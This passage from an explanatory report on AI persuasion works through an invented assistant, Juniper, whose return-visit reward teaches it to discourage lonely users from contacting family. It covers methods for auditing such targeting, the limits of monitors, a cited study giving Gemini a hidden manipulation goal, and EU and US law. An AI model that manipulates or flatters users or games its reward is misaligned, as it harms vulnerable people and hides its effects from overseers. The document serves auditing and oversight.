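Simon says that making messages persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and only 1.7% of the voters the campaign texted replied. If each of them moved by the 12.9 points that AISI measured and no one else moved, the average shift across everyone texted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. The laboratory result could therefore be correct even if the campaign's average effect were too small to notice. The cost per persuaded voter can still be low because text messages are cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion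 costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

The same arithmetic supports the other explanation for the silence, that effects exist but nobody is in a position to measure them. To detect a 0.2-point change in a close two-way vote, a researcher would need roughly a million people in each of two randomly assigned groups, and would have to know who received the messages and how each person voted. Campaigns rarely run such tests and have little reason to publish them, and covert operators have even less reason. Tadepalli notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report gained any real audience, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught and may leave out more effective ones.

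An operation may also have a goal that opinion surveys don't measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers discuss Russian campaigns that try to change what people talk about, regardless of what they believe. The researchers traced invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Jackson adds that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor such operations. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suspected that the real damage was to trust.

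Effects that can't be measured are convenient to believe in, so claims about them deserve little credence by default. The response rates for mass advertising and cold text messages favour the simpler explanation that few people pay attention. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

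The silence is much weaker evidence about covert, personalised replies. Tadepalli asks whether readers have seen any AI persuasion online that works. In February 2025, members of ChangeMyView would have answered no, even though some of them were awarding deltas to AI-written comments. The obstacle Simon describes doesn't apply on that forum, because people go there to read arguments against their own views. It doesn't apply to chatbots either. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with them every week, some about politics, so a company that wanted to influence those users would already have their attention.

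## A worked audit of a system that remembers its users

A company whose assistant already has people's attention could train it to influence them without the users, or even the company, noticing. Each message looks like an ordinary helpful reply, and users see only the messages sent to them. The effect on most people is small, so an average over all users hides a large effect on a few. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training that rewards return visits will favour whatever brings people back.

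### Why asking users is not enough

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, shows how little you can learn by asking people whether an assistant influenced them. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, assessing whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. They made four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, and the analysts did not know that the researchers had assigned it a side.

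On the four choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that those who had already taken the other side switched in 60% of cases. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

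KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the trial was small and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent's effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Both options were always defensible, so the results don't show that experts would accept bad advice. People also tend to justify a choice without saying where they heard their reasons, so analysts who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily denying its influence. Even so, a survey of how these analysts reached their decisions would have missed most of the agent's influence.

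Experience may make people less willing to admit that something influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

Surveys can still reveal a difference between randomly assigned groups. They did in Rahman and colleagues' investment study, although no participant could have known that their own rating was unusually high.

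### An invented assistant

Juniper and all the figures about it are invented. It is an assistant that two million people ask about work, health and family. After each conversation it saves short notes about the user, such as "has a dog" or "divorced last year", and it reads them before the next conversation. Its operator trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the user comes back the next day and 0 otherwise. The notes are part of the model's input during training, so it can learn to tailor its replies to each user to earn the reward.

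Suppose this training has taught Juniper to discourage some users from turning to other people. It does this only with users whose notes suggest that they rely on it for company, and in half of their conversations. These users make up about 2% of the total, the same share that was enough for targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiments. For example, when one of them thinks of phoning her sister about a problem, Juniper says that the sister sounds busy and offers to talk the problem through.

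The habit therefore affects 1% of all conversations. If auditors read 100 conversations chosen at random, the chance that they find no example is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. They would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Even then, they might not recognise it, because a remark about a busy sister looks harmless to someone who has not seen Juniper's messages to other users.

### Two users who differ in one fact

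The auditors begin with a paired-profile test, which needs only ordinary accounts. They create two test users with the same history, except that one has mentioned having nobody to talk to in the evenings. Both then ask Juniper whether to phone a sister about a problem at work. The auditors use new accounts for each repetition, because Juniper would otherwise remember the previous test. They send both requests at the same time in case the operator updates the model. A judge decides whether each reply discourages the call, without knowing which user received it.

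If half of the replies to the lonely user are harmful, the chance that ten pairs reveal none is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. One harmful reply would not prove that loneliness caused it, since a language model's replies vary anyway. Five harmful replies out of ten for the lonely user and none out of ten for the other would be fairly good evidence that loneliness matters, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the counts were ten out of twenty and none out of twenty, that probability would fall to about 1 in 2,300.

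This works so well because the auditors picked the right trait. If they test 40 traits and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about two harmless traits could look suspicious. Testing each trait with 20 pairs of conversations takes 1,600 conversations in total and can give results strong enough to rule out such false leads. But 40 traits form 780 combinations of two, and testing all of those the same way would take 31,200 conversations. The auditors could easily miss a behavior that the system shows only to users who are both lonely and recently bereaved.

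Researchers at Meta ran a similar test on 14 models. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a specific invented person. They sent each message with no profile, with that person's profile, and with someone else's. They measured inappropriate agreement, in which a model doesn't challenge a claim it should have.

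The person's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while another person's profile hardly changed it. The increase appeared in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These results suggest that auditors need to test requests where the user's trait is relevant. They will probably learn nothing from a lonely test user who asks Juniper for a pasta recipe. An effect of about 7 points also takes much more testing to detect than Juniper's habit. To detect a rise from 20% to 27%, auditors would need about 570 conversations of each kind.

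Their automated judge agreed with human verdicts on 92 to 93% of examples, which is good enough for this purpose. Suppose a judge mislabels 7.5% of harmful replies and 7.5% of harmless ones. True harm rates of 50% and 0% would then appear as 50% and 7.5%. The errors shrink the difference from 50 points to 42.5, which is still large.

The test accounts also need memories, so the audit can't use the usual and cheapest method, which is to send questions through a programming interface where the model has no stored information about anyone. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. Asked which companies to recommend, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in tests without memory but only 35% for real users. Replies to simulated users with a written profile varied at least as much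 as replies to real users, while replies to simulated users with only old conversations varied less. The study shows that tests without memory can mislead, but it doesn't show which facts about people changed the answers, because real accounts differ in many ways at once.

A third test user, with memory switched off, would reveal effects that comparing the pair would miss. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that overuse what they remember, compared replies with and without memory and found that memory made the wording more deferential for users of all backgrounds. If Juniper flattered everyone it remembered, both users in a pair would receive the same flattery and the test would find no difference.

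A clear difference between the replies to the paired users proves that the fact about the user changed the reply. It does not prove that training on return visits taught Juniper to do this, because the original model might have done the same. It also does not show that anyone followed the advice.

### A holdout group

To learn whether Juniper changes what people do, its operator has to withhold something from a randomly chosen holdout group and compare the outcomes. The number of people needed in each group is

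n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For the gain of 0.43 percentage points that AISI measured for personal data, with a standard deviation of 25, the formula gives about 53,000 people per group. Few outside researchers could recruit that many, but for Juniper's operator two such groups are about 5% of its users.

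A holdout can miss harm to a minority unless the operator analyzes that minority separately. Suppose Juniper's habit lowers a score for how readily people turn to friends and family by 20 points among the 2% of users who are lonely and does not affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.4 points, and detecting that takes about 61,000 people per group. Among lonely users, the difference is 20 points, so 25 of them per group are enough, which is about how many a random group of 1,250 users would contain. The operator has to choose this subgroup before seeing the results, because if it compares enough subgroups, some will differ by chance.

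The operator also has to decide what to withhold. Switching off memory for some users measures what the personal data adds, and giving some users the original model, from before it was trained on return visits, measures what that training adds. Neither comparison alone shows whether the training taught Juniper to exploit the notes. To test that, the operator needs four groups, with and without memory under each model, to see whether memory does more harm under the trained model than under the original. This takes twice as many people per group as either simpler comparison. To detect a difference of 0.43 points, the operator would need about 106,000 people in each group, or roughly a fifth of Juniper's users.

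The outcome the audit measures must differ from the reward. Juniper's habit would look like an improvement if judged by return visits, just as the flattering GPT-4o update did in OpenAI's A/B tests. OpenAI later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Juniper's operator could instead ask users after some months how often they had seen friends, whether they had kept medical appointments, and whether they regretted following any advice.

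### Removing the attributes

If the holdout reveals harm, the operator can find out whether the notes cause it. The easiest way is to take past conversations with lonely users, delete the notes and have the same model reply again. If the share of discouraging replies falls from 50% to 2%, the notes trigger most of them.

An operator that uses a reward model can run the same comparison on it. If the reward model predicts that 70% of users will return after a discouraging reply when their notes mention loneliness, but only 50% when the notes are blank, it has learned which users discouragement works on. This test would also catch a system that uses best-of-k selection.

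A test that takes more compute is to train a second model from the same starting point, with the notes removed throughout training. If this model never develops the habit, the notes were necessary for training to produce it. Deleting notes from a finished model cannot show this, because it only tests how the model uses them now.

Both methods can be falsely reassuring, because people reveal the same facts in conversation. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a profile followed by a long conversation with the same person raised inappropriate agreement by 3.53 points. The profile accounted for only 1.82 points, so deleting it would have left nearly half of the effect. Conversation length doesn't explain the rest, because an equally long conversation about science, mathematics and programming lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. But long conversations with a different person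 raised it, so some of the remaining effect may come from personal conversation in general.

If deleting Juniper's notes greatly reduces the harm, the operator has strong evidence that the notes contribute to it. If deleting them changes little, Juniper may be inferring loneliness from what users write, or it may treat all users the same way.

### The reward and its data

The tests so far look for a habit that Juniper already has, but the training data can also show an incentive to develop one. To look for one, the operator gathers all past conversations in which a user mentioned contacting a friend or relative, sorts them by how Juniper replied, and counts how many users returned the next day.

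| Juniper's reply | Lonely users who returned | Other users who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the contact | 55% | 60% |
| Suggested talking to Juniper instead | 70% | 50% |

The reward is 15 points higher for lonely users when Juniper discourages contact, and 10 points lower for the rest. Training would therefore favour a model that told the two groups apart, and the operator could see this before the model had learned to do so. The table doesn't prove that discouraging contact caused these differences, because nobody assigned the replies at random. Juniper may have discouraged contact mainly when users were upset, and upset users may be more likely to return anyway. To reduce this problem, the operator can send the model nearly identical messages many times, measure how often each kind of reply occurs by chance, and compare only conversations where both kinds were likely.

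Averages can also hide problems in training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies from language models. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which is evidence against the simple theory that people teach models to flatter them.

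In Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on replies, the overall margin was 8.6 points, but it was 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. A developer who checked only Chatbot Arena's overall margin would have missed the cases most likely to teach a model to endorse bad judgements.

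Sometimes a language model assigns the rewards using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

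The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, one at a time, and on criteria for their opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so a short trial run would have made the problem look negligible. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows how well-meant instructions can reward harmful agreement, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

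### Traits that the model infers

Juniper may respond to facts that never appear in its notes. Language models infer things about users from what they write, and these inferences exist as patterns of activity inside the model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for reading and overwriting these patterns. The method uses the model itself to learn a compact representation of the user from ordinary, unlabelled conversations. When the researchers changed what the model had inferred about a user's intentions, they changed whether it refused the same request.

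With this method, the auditors can run a paired-profile test on a single conversation. They choose a conversation in which Juniper discouraged a phone call, overwrite the model's inference that the user is lonely, and generate the reply again. If the discouragement disappears, the inference probably caused it. Reading the inference without changing it would be weaker evidence, because a model can represent a fact that has no effect on its reply.

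The auditors need access to the model's internals, which usually requires the operator's cooperation. They still have to choose which traits to examine. Overwriting one trait may also disturb correlated traits, such as age or low mood, so they should check that replies on unrelated subjects stay the same. If the system uses best-of-k selection, they would also have to examine the reward model.

### Monitoring the logs

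The operator can also have a second model read every conversation and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose this monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its usefulness still depends on how common the harm is. The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

| Harmful conversations | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
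|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,300 | 69 | 999 | 6% |

The first row uses Juniper's rate. The last uses a real rate, the share of conversations with signs of distorted beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, according to Tech Digest. If a less accurate monitor misjudged 7% of harmful conversations and 7% of harmless ones, only 12% of its alerts would be right, even at Juniper's rate.

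Checking the flagged conversations with a second monitor can remove most of the false alerts. When the harm affects one conversation in 1,000, a second monitor with the same error rates as the first would keep 81 of the 90 correct alerts and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alerts would be right. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but they may well be wrong about the same conversations.

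The operator can also learn from the alerts without checking each one, by comparing how often they occur in different groups of users. Juniper's monitor would flag 45.5% of lonely users' conversations (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1%) and 1% of everyone else's. A gap that large would reveal a problem even if nobody knew which alerts were right. As with the holdout, though, the operator has to think of grouping users by loneliness.

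A monitor that reads one conversation at a time may still miss the habit, because each remark seems reasonable on its own. A monitor that reads several months of a user's conversations is more likely to catch it, because it can detect that Juniper called the sister busy every time the user thought of phoning her. But this monitoring intrudes on users' privacy, since another system reads their most personal conversations and the operator sorts users by how lonely they seem.

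### Attempts and successes

It also matters whether a monitor counts attempts at manipulation or successes, because frequent attempts need not succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side. For some of these participants, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, and for the others it was instructed not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

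An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' opinions or behaviour on policy. Both did better than the cards on several measures. But with investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, and with food supplements it was better at reversing them.

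Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Participants who received them were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who saw the model disparage other people or groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. A monitor that counts manipulative tactics measures process harm, while a holdout is better suited to measuring outcome harm. Juniper could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because it discourages people politely, without obvious threats or guilt. Another model might keep trying to make users feel guilty without success, and its operator would have reason to stop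 it even if a holdout showed no effect.

Scripted test users may also be unreliable, since Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones in the experiments. Results from one country may not hold in another, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study did not test highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, which is what Juniper's habit amounts to, so it cannot show how successful that would be.

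### Harmful targeting and useful adaptation

An assistant can have a good reason to give two users different replies. For example, it should suggest swimming to someone whose knee injury it remembers, and running to someone without one. To judge a difference, the auditors can compare Juniper's personalised reply with the one it gives without the notes, and check whether personalisation raises the reward and whether it makes the reply better for the user.

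They can answer the first question from the return visits. For the second, they can have independent advisers rate both replies without knowing which is which. The advisers need to see the user's circumstances, or they might mark down the advice to swim. Suppose the advisers rate the swimming advice 8 out of 10 and the general advice to run 4, while return visits stay the same. Personalisation has then helped the user without increasing the reward. Suppose also that, for the lonely user, they rate the encouragement to phone her sister 8 and the suggestion to stay with Juniper 3, but the suggestion to stay brings more people back. This should worry an operator, because the reward rises as the advice gets worse.

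Separating the tone of a reply from its judgement also helps. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models without any profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. A system can usefully adapt to someone who dislikes criticism by correcting them more tactfully, but it shouldn't drop the correction, because the person's attitude has no bearing on whether their claim is true.

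A conversation is hard to judge when the user knows that Juniper encourages her to stay, has friends she could call, and prefers its company anyway. Advisers who rate it badly may be imposing their own idea of a good life. The auditors can show users like her both replies and ask which one they would want Juniper to give them in future. Their answers are better evidence than return visits, but months of such conversations may have partly shaped their preferences. The operator should therefore also ask new users, before Juniper has had time to influence them.

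## Laws and platform measures

Juniper's operator could be breaking European Union law even though it never told Juniper to discourage lonely users from phoning their families. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans manipulative techniques in point (a) and the exploitation of vulnerable people in point (b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

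### Manipulative techniques

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide point (a) into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do so in effect, by making them much less able to take an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
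4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Juniper meets the first condition if its operator offers it in the EU. In the second condition, the Commission applies the word "purposefully" to the technique, whatever the company intended. One of its examples is a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation can game the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate.

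The guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm, but they do not define "incidental". Juniper's discouraging remarks seem not to qualify, because training made them more common when they brought users back. Its operator could still argue that they were a by-product of training for return visits. A better example of incidental behaviour would be a model that occasionally discouraged a phone call by chance.

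For the third condition, an authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. The authority normally considers an average member of the group that the system affects. When manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission also allows it to consider specific individuals. This matters for Juniper because the evidence of harm would come from its lonely users, not its average user.

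Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, how long it lasts, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Months of growing isolation among 40,000 lonely users might qualify, though one missed phone call would not, since the guidelines mention that emotional dependence on a companion app could lead to significant harm. But the operator's records of return visits do not show isolation, so an authority would have to find that evidence elsewhere.

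The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation would be an easier case, because it encourages a recovering user to take methamphetamine, which directly endangers his health. The Commission describes a similar chatbot that is meant to promote healthy habits but exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise. That chatbot would fall under the ban even if its provider did not intend this.

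Authorities also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. This is an objective test, so a company can't escape it by failing to check for harm. Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024, so a company that now trains on user ratings will find it hard to argue that this kind of targeting was unforeseeable.

### Vulnerable groups

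Point (b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these groups are less able to protect themselves.

The ban protects only a short list of groups. The Commission explicitly leaves out loneliness because anyone may experience it, although point (a) may still cover exploiting it. Juniper's habit therefore falls outside the ban that seems to describe it best. The ban probably also leaves out dependence on a chatbot, the trait that Williams and colleagues gave their exploitable users. It would cover a system that learned to single out people with a mental disability or people in extreme poverty.

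Nothing in training makes a system use legal categories, and it may instead learn a proxy, a cue that correlates with one of them. Under the guidelines, using low-income postcodes to target ads for predatory loans would count as exploitation, but using someone's phone model or how much they travel would not. A cue like the favourite colours in Williams and colleagues' experiment would be hard to classify, because an authority would first have to discover the cue and then show that it closely matched a protected group.

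The guidelines are more lenient about accidental bias here. A system that disproportionately harms poor people because its training data is biased does not automatically count as exploiting them, but it does if the company knows about the discrimination and the likely harm and fails to act. A company that never compares groups of users may never find out. The foreseeability test under point (a) gives it a stronger reason to make that comparison.

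### How much the bans can do

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Under the guidelines, the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high.

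Most personalised persuasion therefore remains legal. The Commission does not regard advertising as manipulative in itself, even when AI tailors it to people's preferences. Both bans also exclude manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm, although other laws may apply to it. Ads written by a model trained on clicks, such as AdLlama, would normally be far below this threshold of harm.

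Anyone affected may complain to the national authority. However, Juniper's users see only their own conversations, so those with the strongest grounds for complaint are unlikely to know they have them.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies when a company collects personal data and decides what to do with it. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice found that calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan is profiling. A reward model that uses a donor's profile to predict whether she will give makes the same kind of calculation, so this would count as profiling even if every message the model selected looked generic.

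A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as the person's consent. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions. People can ask for a copy of their data, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Meta needed consent to personalise ads using data about what people did outside its services.

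Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Juniper's remarks about a busy sister are unlikely to count as such decisions, even if Juniper makes many of them.

Data protection law is better at controlling which facts a persuasive system may use than what the system learns to do with them. If a user agrees that Juniper may remember her divorce so that it can give better advice, the operator can more easily justify keeping those notes. But when she agrees, she cannot know that training Juniper to increase return visits will teach it to use the notes to bring her back, and the operator may not know either.

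### Platforms, feeds and researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. It also prohibits them from showing profiled ads to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The first rule would prevent a platform from using a recorded illness to choose an ad. Loneliness, debt and gullibility are not sensitive data as such, though a record of debt or loneliness may reveal something about a person's health.

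Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The experiment on X suggests that switching to that version may not undo what the personalised feed has already changed.

The largest platforms must also keep a public repository of the ads they have shown, including the advertiser, dates, number of people reached and main targeting criteria. A researcher can use it to find an advertiser that targets pensioners with loan offers. But the entry may list no target group if the advertiser sets no criteria and the delivery system finds the pensioners by itself, as Meta's did with men and women in El Fraihi and colleagues' field test. The repository also does not include the reward used to optimize an ad's wording.

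Article 40 of the DSA is more useful for questions like these. It lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers could ask for the results of a platform's own A/B tests, broken down by type of user. But they can't use the article to make a platform run a new experiment, so if nobody has kept a holdout group, the data they need may not exist.

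Most of this does not apply to Juniper. An assistant that talks to each user privately may not count as an online platform under the DSA, and with two million users, Juniper would be far below the threshold for the stricter duties. However, the Commission notes that the AI Act's bans apply to chatbots from companies that the DSA does not cover.

### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, comes closest to regulating personalised persuasion directly. It allows online political ads to be targeted only with data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. It bans profiling based on sensitive data, even with consent, and bans targeting people more than a year below voting age. Each ad must also carry information about who paid for it and how it was targeted, including any use of AI.

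Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU before the regulation on political advertising began to apply. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. The regulation did not ban political ads, but the two companies' decisions removed them from two of the largest advertising networks, including ads that used no personal data.

This removed less persuasive power than it may seem, if personal data adds as little to the persuasiveness of ads as it did in AISI's experiments. It also removed some transparency, because paid ads carry a label and name their sponsor, while ordinary political posts do not. Recommender systems still use people's profiles to choose which of those posts to show them. A campaign's own chatbot would probably count as political advertising, but a general assistant that discusses an election because a user asked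 probably would not.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act has advanced furthest. Parliament approved it in June 2026 and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of people. The changes keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

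The part on data protection is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not always count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. A company that replaced names with codes before training a reward model could then have argued that the GDPR no longer applied to its records. The member states rejected this change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They accepted the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards.

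Talks with Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position. Its negotiations paused in December because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

The Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The DSA has a similar rule, but it covers only platforms and has large exceptions. The proposal would not require significant harm, so it could apply to cases that the AI Act leaves out. It is less clear whether an "interface" includes the words a chatbot writes. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues,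 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects that need a closer look.

The proposal would also extend the DSA's limits on profiled ads to traders that are not platforms. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this ban is missing from the proposal's article on personalised advertising. The ban might have covered lonely and recently bereaved people, whom point (b) of the AI Act leaves out.

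The Commission estimates that the whole proposal would prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, which would not apply until a year after it enters into force.

### The United States

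The United States has no federal counterpart to these rules, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To count as unfair, a practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh, but the harm doesn't have to be intended. A chatbot that talked users into ruinous investments could meet this test. Juniper might not, because the agency has traditionally given little weight to emotional harm unless it comes with a loss of money or damage to health.

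Many US states let residents opt out of targeted advertising. In California this right mainly covers data that companies pass to one another, so it does little to restrict an assistant that learns from its own conversations. The First Amendment strongly protects political messages, so a US rule like the EU's Regulation 2024/900 would be difficult to defend in court.

### Persuasion in laboratories' safety frameworks

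The leading AI laboratories also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o, a medium risk for persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covers severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

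OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after the new framework. Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have prevented the update, because OpenAI's tests measured how well a model argued, including on posts from ChangeMyView, and not whether it told users what they wanted to hear.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Its later experiments with Gemini show how a laboratory might measure a model's ability to do this.

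The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its description of this risk includes personalised targeting. Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI and Google both signed. Their signatures reduce the difference between the two companies, because OpenAI committed to assessing a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

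All of these documents mainly address very large-scale harm. An assistant that isolated 40,000 people would fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It might not score highly on a test of persuasive ability either, since suggesting that someone's sister is busy takes no unusual skill. Detecting this behavior depends on how a company trains and monitors its products after the model has passed its safety tests.

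### Changing what the system learns from

A company can weaken the incentive to target people by keeping their attributes out of the reward. In the earlier example with invented ratings, a reward model that cannot distinguish exploitable users from the rest predicts a rating of about 2.1 for encouragement and 7.9 for sound advice for every user. Training then favors sound advice for everyone, even if the policy has access to the notes.

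This works only if the reward comes from a reward model, which Juniper doesn't have. Juniper's reward is whether a particular user came back, and training connects that result to a conversation that includes her notes. Hiding the notes from the reward calculation would change nothing, because the reward would still be based on what she did. Even with a reward model, the company would have to remove personal details from the conversations as well as the notes, which is difficult to do thoroughly.

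Training with a blind reward model can make advice worse for people with unusual needs. Suppose that 5% of users have a bad knee and rate advice to swim at 8 and advice to run at 4, while everyone else rates swimming at 6 and running at 8. The blind reward model predicts the average ratings: 6.1 for swimming and 7.8 for running. The original language model may have learned that running is bad for an injured knee, but this training would push it towards recommending running to everyone.

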